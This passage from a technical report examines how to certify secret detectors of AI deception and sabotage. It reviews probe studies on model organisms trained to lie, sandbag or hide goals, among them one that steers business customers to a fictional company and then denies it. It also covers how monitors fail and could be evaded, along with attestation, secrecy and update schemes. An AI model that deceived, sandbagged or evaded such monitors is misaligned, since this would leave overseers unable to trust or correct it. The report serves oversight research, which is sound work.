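|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROCs fell less, so the scores still contained some information that was lost when the thresholds were applied. The thresholds came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and the organisms' answers were evidently too different from those for the thresholds to work.

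A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the team had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. A tester can prove that an organism is lying only by detecting its hidden belief, so the test set can include only lies that at least one method can already detect.

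#### Hidden underperformance

The UK institute has met similar problems with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Its early probes for sandbagging looked good, but became less reliable on larger models, harder tasks and models trained to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind trial in which one team prepared ten models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Probes showed promise only after the trial, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. Ten models and one investigating team were also too few to estimate a detection rate. According to Cooney and colleagues, the institute's researchers admitted that the models they had trained to sandbag "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", in which case there was no intention to sandbag for a probe to detect.

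#### The strongest results so far

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, partly on the same organisms. They avoided most of the labelling problem in training by using falsehoods visible in the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and estimated that fewer than 1% were mislabelled. Their larger probes read many tokens and several layers at once. During testing, the team often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

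To test sabotage detection, they gave agents an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something harmful on the side. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than the 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where a probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model. However, the team set those thresholds on the test data, so recall at a threshold fixed beforehand might be lower. On one set of long tasks, the follow-up question also had to mention "a hidden side task" because vaguer wording produced too many false alarms.

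The probes also did well on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. The team tested seven of the UK institute's organisms and one of its own, and the AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms in maths. However, a simpler method that used no probe did about as well on the typical organism. It measured how likely the model was to answer "No" to the question about its truthfulness. These organisms may not be hiding their goals very deeply.

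Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe did not fail on the maths organism, because the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But Cooney and colleagues found that on 94% of new maths questions, their maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. Both could be right if the model has the plan in mind while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself.

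A developer can explain any miss by saying that the model wasn't really lying, so the certifier should settle the labels, and the rules for disputing them, before anyone sees the detector's scores.

### Whether success carries over to unplanned misbehaviour

A certifier cares about organisms mainly as stand-ins for a commercial model that starts deceiving people without anyone having trained it to. The FAR.AI results are the best evidence that detectors can carry over from organisms to such a model. The probes were trained mostly on artificial conversations written by other models, yet they worked on agents carrying out long tasks and on hidden goals. They also worked on political censorship, which no safety researcher had built into the models. Models from Chinese developers sometimes repeated official falsehoods when asked 90 sensitive questions, and the probes separated these from truthful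 answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. That test was easier because it left out ambiguous answers.

Detectors also seem to work better on larger models, at least when the models lie under instruction. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all four of their detectors improved as the models became more capable. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their probes performed at chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. The early sandbagging probes' trouble with larger models may therefore have come more from the tasks or the training than from the models' size.

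The main argument against relying on such tests is that nobody has a collection of confirmed cases of strategic deception to test on. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise, but they argue that a developer who acts on an alarm, perhaps by delaying a product, needs evidence that the detector also works on serious cases. Fine-tuning doesn't automatically supply that evidence, because it shapes what a model does and may leave its beliefs unchanged.

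The organisms may also be too easy to detect. Cooney and colleagues made theirs from answers that a model gave under instructions, so the lies may still resemble instructed ones inside the model. Nobody trained those organisms to evade a detector. Different kinds of deception may also not share a signal. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in activation space that carried information about deception, depending on the model. In the 70-billion-parameter test described earlier, the detector could barely recognise the few lies that the model told without instructions.

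A model may also misbehave only under certain conditions. FAR.AI trained its own model organism to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-positive rate. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model was talking to free-tier customers, with whom it behaved normally. FAR.AI suggests that the model's free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested only free accounts would have missed the harmful behaviour, even though it was in the same weights.

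It seems plausible that test results generalize to statements that a model would itself call false in a neutral setting. There is much less reason to expect this for a model that conceals a plan without saying anything false, since FAR.AI's probes don't try to detect misleading truths. It is also unproven for a model that has learned to avoid the detector.

### Cases that look identical to the instrument

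Some limits remain however good the probes become. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the principle that an evaluator's verdict can depend only on what it perceives. If O(s) is what an instrument records in situation s, and f is the rule that turns the record into a verdict, then

O(s₁) = O(s₂) implies f(O(s₁)) = f(O(s₂))

If an honest case and a deceptive one leave the same record, any rule based on that record will treat them alike. Collecting more data of the same kind or moving the threshold doesn't help.

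This can happen even when the activations differ, as the three-number probe shows. With weights (1.5, 0.5, −1), the activations (2, −1, 0.5) and (0, 4, 0) both give a weighted sum of 2, so both score 0.73. If the first came from a lie and the second from an honest answer, no threshold could separate them. A second probe with weights (3, 1, −2) would not help, because it gives 4 in both cases. A probe with weights (0, 1, 0) would help, because it gives −1 for the first and 4 for the second. Mahran proves more generally that an extra monitor adds something only if it separates a pair of cases that the existing monitors confuse. Ten deception probes trained on the same corpus could therefore easily detect little more than one of them would alone.

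No test of answers alone can detect sandbagging by a strong model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Activations can sometimes distinguish models that give the same answers. FAR.AI took two model organisms that both denied the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and removed their written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same form. A probe on their activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. But the probe misses some cases, so a negative result can't prove that a model has no hidden goal.

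Mahran's result describes a worst case and doesn't predict that detectors will fail in practice. Exact imitation is difficult, and a better evaluator might notice the differences in an imperfect copy. The argument does help certifiers choose test cases. If every lie in a challenge set comes with an instruction to lie, a lie detector and an instruction detector will get identical results, however large the set is. A certifier learns more from a few cases where the two should disagree, such as correct answers that a model gave despite an instruction to lie.

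### What a certificate could say

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors help auditors as one tool among several, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that detectors support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. FAR.AI's later results strengthen the case for the weak hope but don't provide the confirmed examples that the strong one needs.

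A certificate should therefore describe test results on named families of cases. The figures in this table are invented.

| Wording a certifier could defend | Wording it could not |
|---|---|
| "Flagged 188 of 200 false denials by organism A, and 2 of 1,000 honest denials" | "Detects deception" |
| "Flagged 90% of harmful steps in 14 named scenarios where the agent had secret instructions" | "Detects sabotage" |
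| "Raised no alarms in 500 audit conversations on business accounts" | "The model has no hidden goals" |
| "Flags statements that contradict facts given earlier in the conversation" | "Reads the model's intentions" |

By the earlier calculation, the first row would support a claim of recall above 90%, but only for denials by that organism. Results should appear separately for each organism, because an average over FAR.AI's eight organisms would hide the one on which the probe did barely better than chance.

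The certificate should also explain how the tester established what the model believed, and say whether the lies were instructed, trained or spontaneous. It should include the exact follow-up question, if there was one, and list the families on which the detector failed. The detector's name should describe only what the tests measured, even if the result is as clumsy as "trained-denial detector", because an operator or regulator may not read any further.

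## Certifying a detector whose contents stay secret

Anyone can check a published detector, but publishing it makes it easier to train or prompt a model to evade it. A secret detector is harder to evade, but outsiders can't see whether it is a placeholder or whether it looks for something it shouldn't, such as criticism of a government.

Public agencies have a similar problem when they use AI to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the exact rubric could tailor their applications to it, yet they deserve some proof that the agency used the rubric it had approved. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests running the model in a TEE, which signs a record linking each application to the model, the rubric and the score. An appeals board can check this record without publishing the rubric. Like any attestation, the record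 doesn't show that the result was good. A certifier of secret detectors also needs evidence about what is in the detector file, and can get some in several ways without publishing the file.

### Publishing a hash now and the contents later

The simplest way to certify a secret detector is for its trainer to publish a hash of the package when the detector enters service, and the package itself after the detector is retired. Nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same hash, so the trainer can't swap in a better-looking detector at the end. The monitor's attestations contain the same hash, which confirms that this was the detector that ran. Only the trainer sees the contents until the package is published, after which anyone with access to the model can test the detector on their own texts.

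A short detector needs an extra precaution. GAVEL's readable rules draw on 23 elements, so there are only 1,771 ways to choose three of them. Someone could hash every possible three-element rule until one matched. To prevent this, the trainer adds a long random string to the package before hashing it, and reveals the string along with everything else.

The main drawback is the delay, since a detector with weights of zero could run for a year before anyone noticed. The trainer could also refuse to reveal the package, so somebody independent should hold a copy from the start. If the replacement closely resembles the old detector, revealing the old one also gives away much of the new one.

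An outsider can learn a little about a detector before the reveal. *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (2021) describes a TEE that checks a company's secret source code with an analysis tool and releases only the verdict. A regulator can require a tool from an approved list and use the TEE's measurement to confirm which one ran. A similar tool could check a detector package for weights of zero or a threshold of 1. This would catch the crudest placeholders on the first day, but not weights that point in a random direction.

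*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside the TEE instead of a fixed tool. A verifier asks it questions about the private material, and it answers each one with a signed verdict of true, false, unsure or error. Each signature also covers the number of questions so far and a hash of the transcript, so nobody can drop an answer without being detected. A civil liberties group could use a similar method to ask whether any of a detector's training texts concern political protest. The verdict depends on how well the AI reads the texts, and the AI could learn little from a list of 4,096 weights alone.

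### Testing a secret detector with secret cases

An auditor can also test the detector without seeing it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run secret tests on a secret model. With a detector as a third secret, the procedure would be:

1. A TEE starts from public software and creates an encryption key. It signs an attestation that ties the key to that software.
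2. Each party checks the attestation and uses the key to encrypt its own secret. The developer sends the model, the trainer sends the detector package, and the auditor sends the challenge set and a scoring program.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test. The scoring program runs in a sandbox, so it can't tamper with the rest of the system.
4. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, detector and tests to the result, and publishes it in a public log.

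Everyone sees the result without seeing any other party's secret. In the original design, the TEE that later serves customers checks the model's hash against the log and runs the model only if it matches. A sealed monitor could likewise load only detector packages that have a passing score in the log.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon TEE without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of running on a plain processor without the TEE. The team expected a GPU with TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times. AVERI has since tested a Gemini model on an H100 in a pilot, showing that such GPUs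 can run secret tests on a commercial model. The TEE could also test dozens of detectors on the activations from a single run of the model.

#### What the results give away

A scoring program could leak the detector by hiding the detector's weights in the digits of the result. Limiting the output prevents this. If the program reports only the number of catches out of 200 and the number of false alarms out of 1,000, there are about 201,000 possible outputs, so each result carries less than 18 bits. At 16 bits each, 4,096 weights take up 65,536 bits, so an auditor would need more than 3,600 runs to copy them exactly.

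The limit conflicts with an earlier recommendation that a third party should see the score for every case. One solution is for the TEE itself to calculate the AUROC and how close the scores come to the threshold, then release both figures rounded to two digits.

A trainer that could submit unlimited detectors would also gradually learn what was in the challenge set. For example, a detector that fires on the word "invoice" would reveal how many of the positive cases contain that word. The certifier should therefore limit the number of submissions and replace the cases regularly.

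### Property cards and the certificate behind the test

A signed score of 94% means little if nobody knows whether the test was any good. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines signed test results with certificates. It builds on model cards, the short documents in which companies such as Google describe a model's training and test results. Readers normally have to trust that the company's description is accurate. In Laminator, a TEE runs the test and signs the hash of the model, the hash of the test set and the accuracy. A trusted organisation separately certifies that the test set with that hash is suitable for the purpose. Another certificate specifies which properties a given measuring program may report, since anyone could write a program that always reports 99%.

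For a secret detector, an outsider could combine three statements:

- A certifier has examined the challenge set with hash T and vouches for it.
- A TEE has tested the detector with hash D on T, and reports its recall and false-positive rate.
- The sealed monitor is running D.

Hardware can supply the second and third, but the first requires human judgement. The certifier has to read the challenge set, and so learns its contents, but doesn't have to see the detector or the model.

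Duddu and colleagues tried Laminator only on models with up to about 15 million parameters. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models, using an Intel TEE and an H100. The measurements added less than 11% to the time common operations took on the same hardware. Hashing a large dataset can add much more. One job on a big collection of books went from 5.5 hours to 9.6 when the data stayed on disk, because the TEE had to hash each record as it read it. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the hashing took three seconds. A challenge set of a few thousand texts would easily fit, so hashing time shouldn't be a problem for certifiers.

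Secrecy is a bigger concern because a regulator can repeat a test that someone tampered with, but it can't make a leaked detector secret again. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out physical attacks on the hardware, and treat side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from things like timing, as a separate problem. But the operator of a sealed monitor has the machine in its own building and may have months to attack it. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit on several makers' TEEs makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because an attacker who breaks any one of the TEEs learns the secrets.

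The monitor should send exact scores only to the regulator, because each score from a linear probe is an equation in the probe's unknown weights, and enough of these equations could reveal the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and shared computation

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE's signature, so nobody would have to trust a chipmaker. The developer would commit to the model, the detector and the tests by publishing hashes, then prove the detector's score on those tests.

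The amount of computation needed depends on what the developer has to prove. Bicakci considers such proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters, but Anthropic's FlashProve already handles a larger one. Proving the model's work takes 72 times the usual GPU time, so doing it for 29 positive and 299 harmless cases would take about as much GPU time as serving 24,000 ordinary requests, which a large service handles in well under an hour.

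Proving that a probe was trained correctly also looks practical. A linear probe is a logistic regression, and Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds to carry out and prove one pass of training a logistic regression on 262,144 examples with 1,024 numbers each. They cite it to show how slow such proofs are even for a simple model, but 100 passes would take only about two hours. A trainer could therefore prove that a secret probe was trained on an approved corpus, provided that the activations were genuine.

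A zero-knowledge proof hides secrets only from the person checking it. Whoever produces the proof needs access to the model, the detector and the auditor's challenge set. If the developer produces it, the developer will see both the challenge set and the detector that the regulator is using to monitor it.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input private. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) applies it to drones. A traffic authority checks flight data against a secret rule, both sides learn the outcome, and the authority learns nothing else about the flights. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) notes that earlier systems based on encrypted computation often took tens of minutes to check even simple rules. Its design splits the monitor across several computers and assumes that at least one of them is honest. A linear probe's weighted sum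 is a simple calculation, so an operator holding the activations and a regulator holding the weights might be able to compute it this way. The regulator would still need proof that the operator had supplied the right activations.

| Method | Who sees the model | Who sees the detector | Who sees the tests | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash now, contents later | Developer | Trainer, then everyone | Whoever runs them after the reveal | Nobody until the reveal |
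| Attested test in a TEE | Developer | Trainer | Auditor, and any certifier of the tests | Everyone |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer | Whoever produces the proof | Whoever produces the proof | Everyone |
| Multi-party computation | Developer | Trainer | Auditor | The parties that agreed to receive it |

The attested test is probably the best of these methods for most certifiers today, since it protects all three secrets and already works with large models. But it relies on trusting the hardware, so the slower methods may be worth the extra time in a dispute between parties who don't trust the same chipmaker.

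### Agreeing on what a monitor may look for

Good test results don't show that a detector flags only what it should. A detector could catch 95% of cyberattacks and also flag every conversation about trade unions, and testers wouldn't find out if their challenge set had no texts about unions.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tackles this for AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. The same equipment that searches for bioweapons could search for political opinions, and customers can't tell the difference. The proposed protocol works like this:

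1. The company and the customer agree on a plan that sets out what the monitoring may cover, and both sign it.
2. A TEE runs the plan with an open-source language model as the classifier, so both sides can study how it behaves.
3. When the company submits a query, the TEE first checks whether the plan allows it. It never evaluates a query that falls outside the plan.
4. To change the scope, both sides have to sign again.

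The main use would be for customers whose contracts forbid the AI company from keeping their chats. The company would receive the safety results it needs, and the customer could verify that the company received nothing else. An open-source prototype runs example plans in a real TEE, but no one has seriously tried to break it yet.

The protocol works best when people can read the query. A language model can tell that a question about voting doesn't belong in a plan about bioweapons, though it will sometimes be wrong, and a customer may try to mislead it with instructions hidden in a chat. But the model can't tell from a detector's weights what the detector detects, so the plan for a sealed monitor would have to define the scope through the training texts or a readable rule, and include the hash of the finished detector.

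In the original setting, the person being watched has a veto. For a sealed monitor, the signatories would more likely be a regulator and an operator, who might both be content to widen the scope at users' expense.

### Apple's two-organisation rule

Apple faced the same worry in 2021, when it planned to search iCloud Photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Each phone would have carried an encrypted list of perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay the same when somebody resizes or crops a picture. The phone would have compared every photo with the list during upload, and Apple could have read the matches only after an account reached a threshold, initially 30 matches.

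Apple couldn't check the list itself, because in the United States only one non-governmental organisation may legally possess such images. In its threat model for the system, Apple (2021) therefore assumed that the list might contain other pictures, through error or because somebody had forced an organisation to add them. It proposed several safeguards:

- Only entries supplied by at least two child-safety organisations, in countries under different governments, would go on the list.
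- Apple would publish a hash of the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their phone. An auditor could confirm that Apple had combined the lists correctly, without seeing any images or the organisations' original hashes.
- Every phone in the world would get the same list as part of the operating system, so nobody could send one person a special version.
- Apple's staff would look at the matching pictures before reporting anyone.

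Critics doubted that this was enough. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* called the plans a framework for mass surveillance, and the think tank joined more than 90 civil society organisations in asking Apple to drop them. Two Princeton researchers, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, had built a similar system and concluded that it was dangerous. 9to5Mac reported fears that a repressive government could make Apple use a list of political images. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that reviewers would notice if the flagged pictures weren't abuse images. The two-country rule would have made secret pressure harder, but two friendly governments could still have agreed on what to add. CEPA's *Weighing Child Safety and Privacy* welcomed Apple's decision to delay the system. The blog post *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's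 CSAM Detection* records that Apple later abandoned it.

Mayer and Kulshrestha later looked for better ways to check a secret list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three cryptographic protocols, which the team describes as practical and compatible with existing systems. The first proves to the public that named outside groups approved the list. The second proves that a particular lawful picture isn't on it. The third ensures that users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures. The team doesn't think technology alone can settle whether people should trust such a list.

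### Why a probe is harder to vouch for than a list

Several of these ideas would work for a sealed monitor. Outside groups could sign the hash of a detector package, and a regulator could check that every machine reports the same hash, so that no customer gets a special detector. The other ideas depend on a detector having a definite set of things it matches, and probes have no such set.

Apple emphasised that its matching algorithm "is not an ML classifier" and only tests whether two pictures are the same. When the company compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list, it found three false matches. Google's probe for cyberattacks wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, more than 200,000 times Apple's rate. Waiting for 30 matches wouldn't help much at rates like that. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 harmless requests, so a busy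 customer could reach the threshold in a day.

The second protocol by Scheffler and colleagues loses most of its value when the secret is a probe instead of a list of pictures. With a list, a proof about a picture settles the matter for that picture. Somebody could prove that a secret probe gives a low score to a particular article about a protest, but a slightly different article might still trigger the alarm. The third protocol needs someone to recognise a false match. That is easy with a photo, but when a probe raises an alarm for deception, people may never agree on whether the model was deceiving anyone.

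The two-organisation rule has no exact equivalent for probes either, because two probes have no shared entries to keep. The nearest substitute is for two organisations to train separate detectors and raise an alarm only when both fire. If each detector catches 90% of real cases and their mistakes are independent, both will fire in 81% of real cases.

| Rule | Both detectors work | One never fires | One also looks for trade unions |
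|---|---|---|---|
| Both must fire | Catches 81% | Catches nothing | Mostly harmless, since the other doesn't fire |
| Either may fire | Catches 99% | Catches 90% | Flags conversations about unions |

Requiring both detectors to agree protects users from a detector that looks for too much, but it also lets either organisation disable the monitor by supplying a placeholder that never fires. Similarly, under Apple's rule, if only two organisations had taken part and one had sent an empty list, the combined list would have been empty. The rule was reasonable for Apple, whose critics feared surveillance much more than missed images. A regulator monitoring an AI developer may worry more about placeholders. It would then want an alarm when either detector fires, with some other check on what the detectors look for.

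The two organisations could apply the rule to the training texts instead. Each would label the corpus separately, and the trainer would use only the texts on which they agreed. An auditor could read and count these texts, and neither organisation alone could add union leaflets labelled as cyberattacks. The trained probe will still score every text, including kinds that neither organisation thought to label, so the auditor also needs a challenge set of texts on lawful but sensitive topics that the detector should not flag.

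## Approving, updating and withdrawing detector versions

A test result applies to one detector on one model, and AI companies change their models several times a year. After a change, the hardware may keep loading the old detector and signing correct attestations for it, even if that detector no longer detects anything. Someone has to decide which model changes require a new detector version, who approves it, and when the old version must stop running.

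### What makes a detector out of date

The most common reason to update a detector is a change to the model's weights. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on new examples, and they compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. A successor model may also have a different number of layers, so "layer 30" no longer refers to the same stage of the computation.

A detector can need a new version even if the model stays the same. Someone may find wrong labels in the corpus, or find that the detector misses certain cases, as Google's probe missed cyberattacks after Gemini rewrote them as stories. Training a model on a monitor's output can also make the monitor less reliable.

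In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then changed the models' weights and ran the same probes again. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests a model should refuse.

| Change to the model | Tests where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
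|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, with the new weights in a separate adapter | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning, with the adapter merged into the model | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning on top of compression | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 1,680 fine-tuning tests come from only eight fine-tuning runs, and none of the probes looked for deception, so the percentages could be quite different for other runs or probes. They also varied a lot by probe. The probe for personal data had a large drop in 57% of all tests, and the probe for requests to refuse had one in 8%. AUROC understated some of the damage. For the high-stakes probe, it fell by a median of 0.014, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points.

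An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company can load alongside a model without changing the model's file. Duan found that separate adapters did as much damage as merged ones. A detector package that lists only the hash of the original file would still look valid after an adapter was loaded, so the hash needs to cover adapters too.

The information that a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. When Duan retrained probes on the altered models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the original and altered models, fits a formula that converts the altered model's activations into the original's, and gives the converted activations to the old probe. In a separate trial, this repaired all 111 damaged cases. However, a case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70,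 which is a low standard for a certified detector. The formula would also have to go into the package, because a bad one could disable the probe.

#### Probes that keep their ranking but lose their threshold

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a more reassuring result. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then ran them unchanged on two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

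The threshold carried over less well. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. This problem may not show up in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised the three-number probe's total by 1 for every text, the order would stay the same, but an honest text with a total of −0.5 would go from a score of 0.38 to 0.62 and trigger the alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

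Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses. After they fine-tuned two small models on examples of refusals, ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. All three studies used XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, so the choice of prompts alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Part of it may arise because Tsatsos picked the best layer for each model, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over six layers.

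The token position a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their finished versions. The probes lost little performance when they read the text's own tokens, but more when they read the position where the model was about to answer.

Bakker and Louizos also built a probe that holds up better. They chose a few hundred fixed texts, called anchors, and described every new text by the angle between its activations u and each anchor's activations v:

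angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

The angle between the activations (2, −1, 0.5) and an anchor at (1, 0, 0) is about 29°. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Probes trained on these lists lost 0.1 to 4.2 points after the same fine-tuning.

These probes could transfer to an unrelated model, which ordinary probes can't do. On average, they kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. But a transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79. An outsider could discover this failure only by testing the transferred probe on labelled examples from the new model.

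The evidence supports retesting a detector at its exact threshold after any fine-tuning, and at least spot-checking it after compression. Duan also trained a program to predict which probes a change would damage. He recommends using it to decide what to test first, but warns that it can't replace the test.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model that has a certified deception detector. Detector package 15 contains probe version 11, which a trainer fitted on corpus version 7. The example uses The Update Framework (TUF), a published specification for distributing software updates securely. TUF uses a signed list of approved files, a signed index of the current lists, and a short-lived signed timestamp that identifies the current index.

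| Step | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer hashes the new weights, including any adapters | The model hash, but no version number |
| Refit | An auditor runs the same corpus through the new model, fits the probe and sets the threshold | Probe 11 → 12, package 15 → 16 |
| Test | The auditor uses the old challenge set and then a fresh one | Challenge set 5 → 6 |
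| Compare | The auditor sets the results beside those of package 15 | Nothing |
| Sign | The approvers add the hash of package 16 to the approved list | Approved list 40 → 41 |
| Publish | The list's keeper signs a new index and timestamp | Index 90 → 91, timestamp 900 → 901 |
| Log | The keeper adds the approval to a public log | The log grows by one entry |
| Load | The monitor checks the signatures and the hash, then loads package 16 | The newest list version the monitor has seen, 40 → 41 |
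| Attest | A regulator sends a fresh random number and receives a signed report | The measurement, but no version number |

The corpus stays at version 7 because nobody has edited it. If the update were meant to fix a blind spot, the trainer would add examples of it to the corpus, which would become version 8. The schema version changes only if the package's file format does.

The auditor uses the old challenge set to check whether the new version does worse than the previous one, and the fresh set in case the developer has learned the old cases. For a detector of dangerous requests, the auditor can reuse the old texts. For a deception detector, the auditor has to collect and label new replies, because the old model's replies aren't examples of the new model lying. This will probably be the slowest part of the update.

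When both versions have run on the same requests, the auditor should count the cases where they disagree. Suppose the old version caught 194 of 200 and the new one catches 188. The new version's 12 misses would still support a claim of recall above 90%. But if it missed seven cases that the old version caught, and caught only one that the old version missed, it is probably worse. If the two were equally good, each of those eight disagreements would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of seven or more favoring the old one would be 9 in 256, or 3.5%.

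The public log deters secret approvals. Each new entry changes a hash that covers all the earlier ones, so the log's keeper can't secretly delete an approval that outsiders have already seen. If monitors accept only packages in the log, the approvers can't sign a special detector for one customer without creating a public record. Gloria Z notes that companies selling private AI services need such logs, or some way to audit the source code, to make attestation meaningful to users.

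The old package should stay on the approved list for a while, because companies usually keep an old model running while customers move to the new one. Packages 15 and 16 are both valid, each for its own model, until the last machine running the old model shuts down.

### Three signatures out of five

TUF allows the approved list to require several signatures. If n people or organisations hold keys and any k of them must sign, then k colluding signers can load a bad detector. Any n − k + 1 of them can block a good detector by refusing to sign, since only k − 1 are left. If three of five must sign, any three can load a bad detector or block a good one.

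The last two columns of the table use invented figures. They assume that each of five signers has a 5% chance of approving a particular bad detector and a 10% chance of failing to sign a good one, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Signers who can load a bad detector | Signers who can block a good one | Chance that a bad one is approved | Chance that a good one is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
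| 1 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With five signers, the number needed to load a detector and the number needed to block one always add up to six, so making it harder to load a bad detector makes it easier to block a good one. Requiring three of the five makes both equally hard, which is reasonable only if the two dangers are about equally serious.

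The calculated chances depend heavily on the signers judging independently. If all five rely on the same auditor's report, one mistake or bribe at the auditor could produce all five signatures, so at least some of them would need to run their own tests. Who the signers should be depends on whose interests the monitor has to balance.

Approvals that expire give the blocking group more power, because three of the five signers could end the use of a working detector by not renewing its approval. Withdrawing a faulty detector is harder under the same rule, since it takes three signatures to publish a list without it. A regulator could let any two signers withdraw a detector through a separate list that the monitor also checks. But those two signers could then shut down a company's service if the model has to stop when its detector is withdrawn, or switch off the monitoring if the model keeps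 running without one.

### Old versions, expiry and withdrawal

An operator might prefer an old version with a known blind spot to its replacement. The old package has genuine signatures, so checking them wouldn't stop the operator from installing it. To defend against this, a computer using TUF records the number of the latest list it has accepted and refuses any list with a lower number. A monitor that has accepted list 41 would reject list 40.

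If the monitor stores the number on an ordinary disk, the operator can restore last month's copy of the disk, and the monitor will accept last month's list. The number therefore needs storage that the operator can't reset, or a regulator has to notice the old measurement in the next attestation.

If a new version turns out to be worse, the approvers can restore the old one by putting its weights into package 17 and approving that package on list 42. The monitor then accepts the old probe as the newest version, and the log records who restored it.

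An operator can also block all updates, so that the monitor never receives notice of list 41. TUF calls this a freeze attack and protects against it with expiry dates. Someone must re-sign the timestamp at regular intervals, and a computer that can't get a fresh one reports a possible attack. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign software, describes these "heartbeats" as the framework's most controversial part, aimed at a fairly narrow threat. But the threat is central for a sealed monitor, because the operator who might want to block updates also runs the network.

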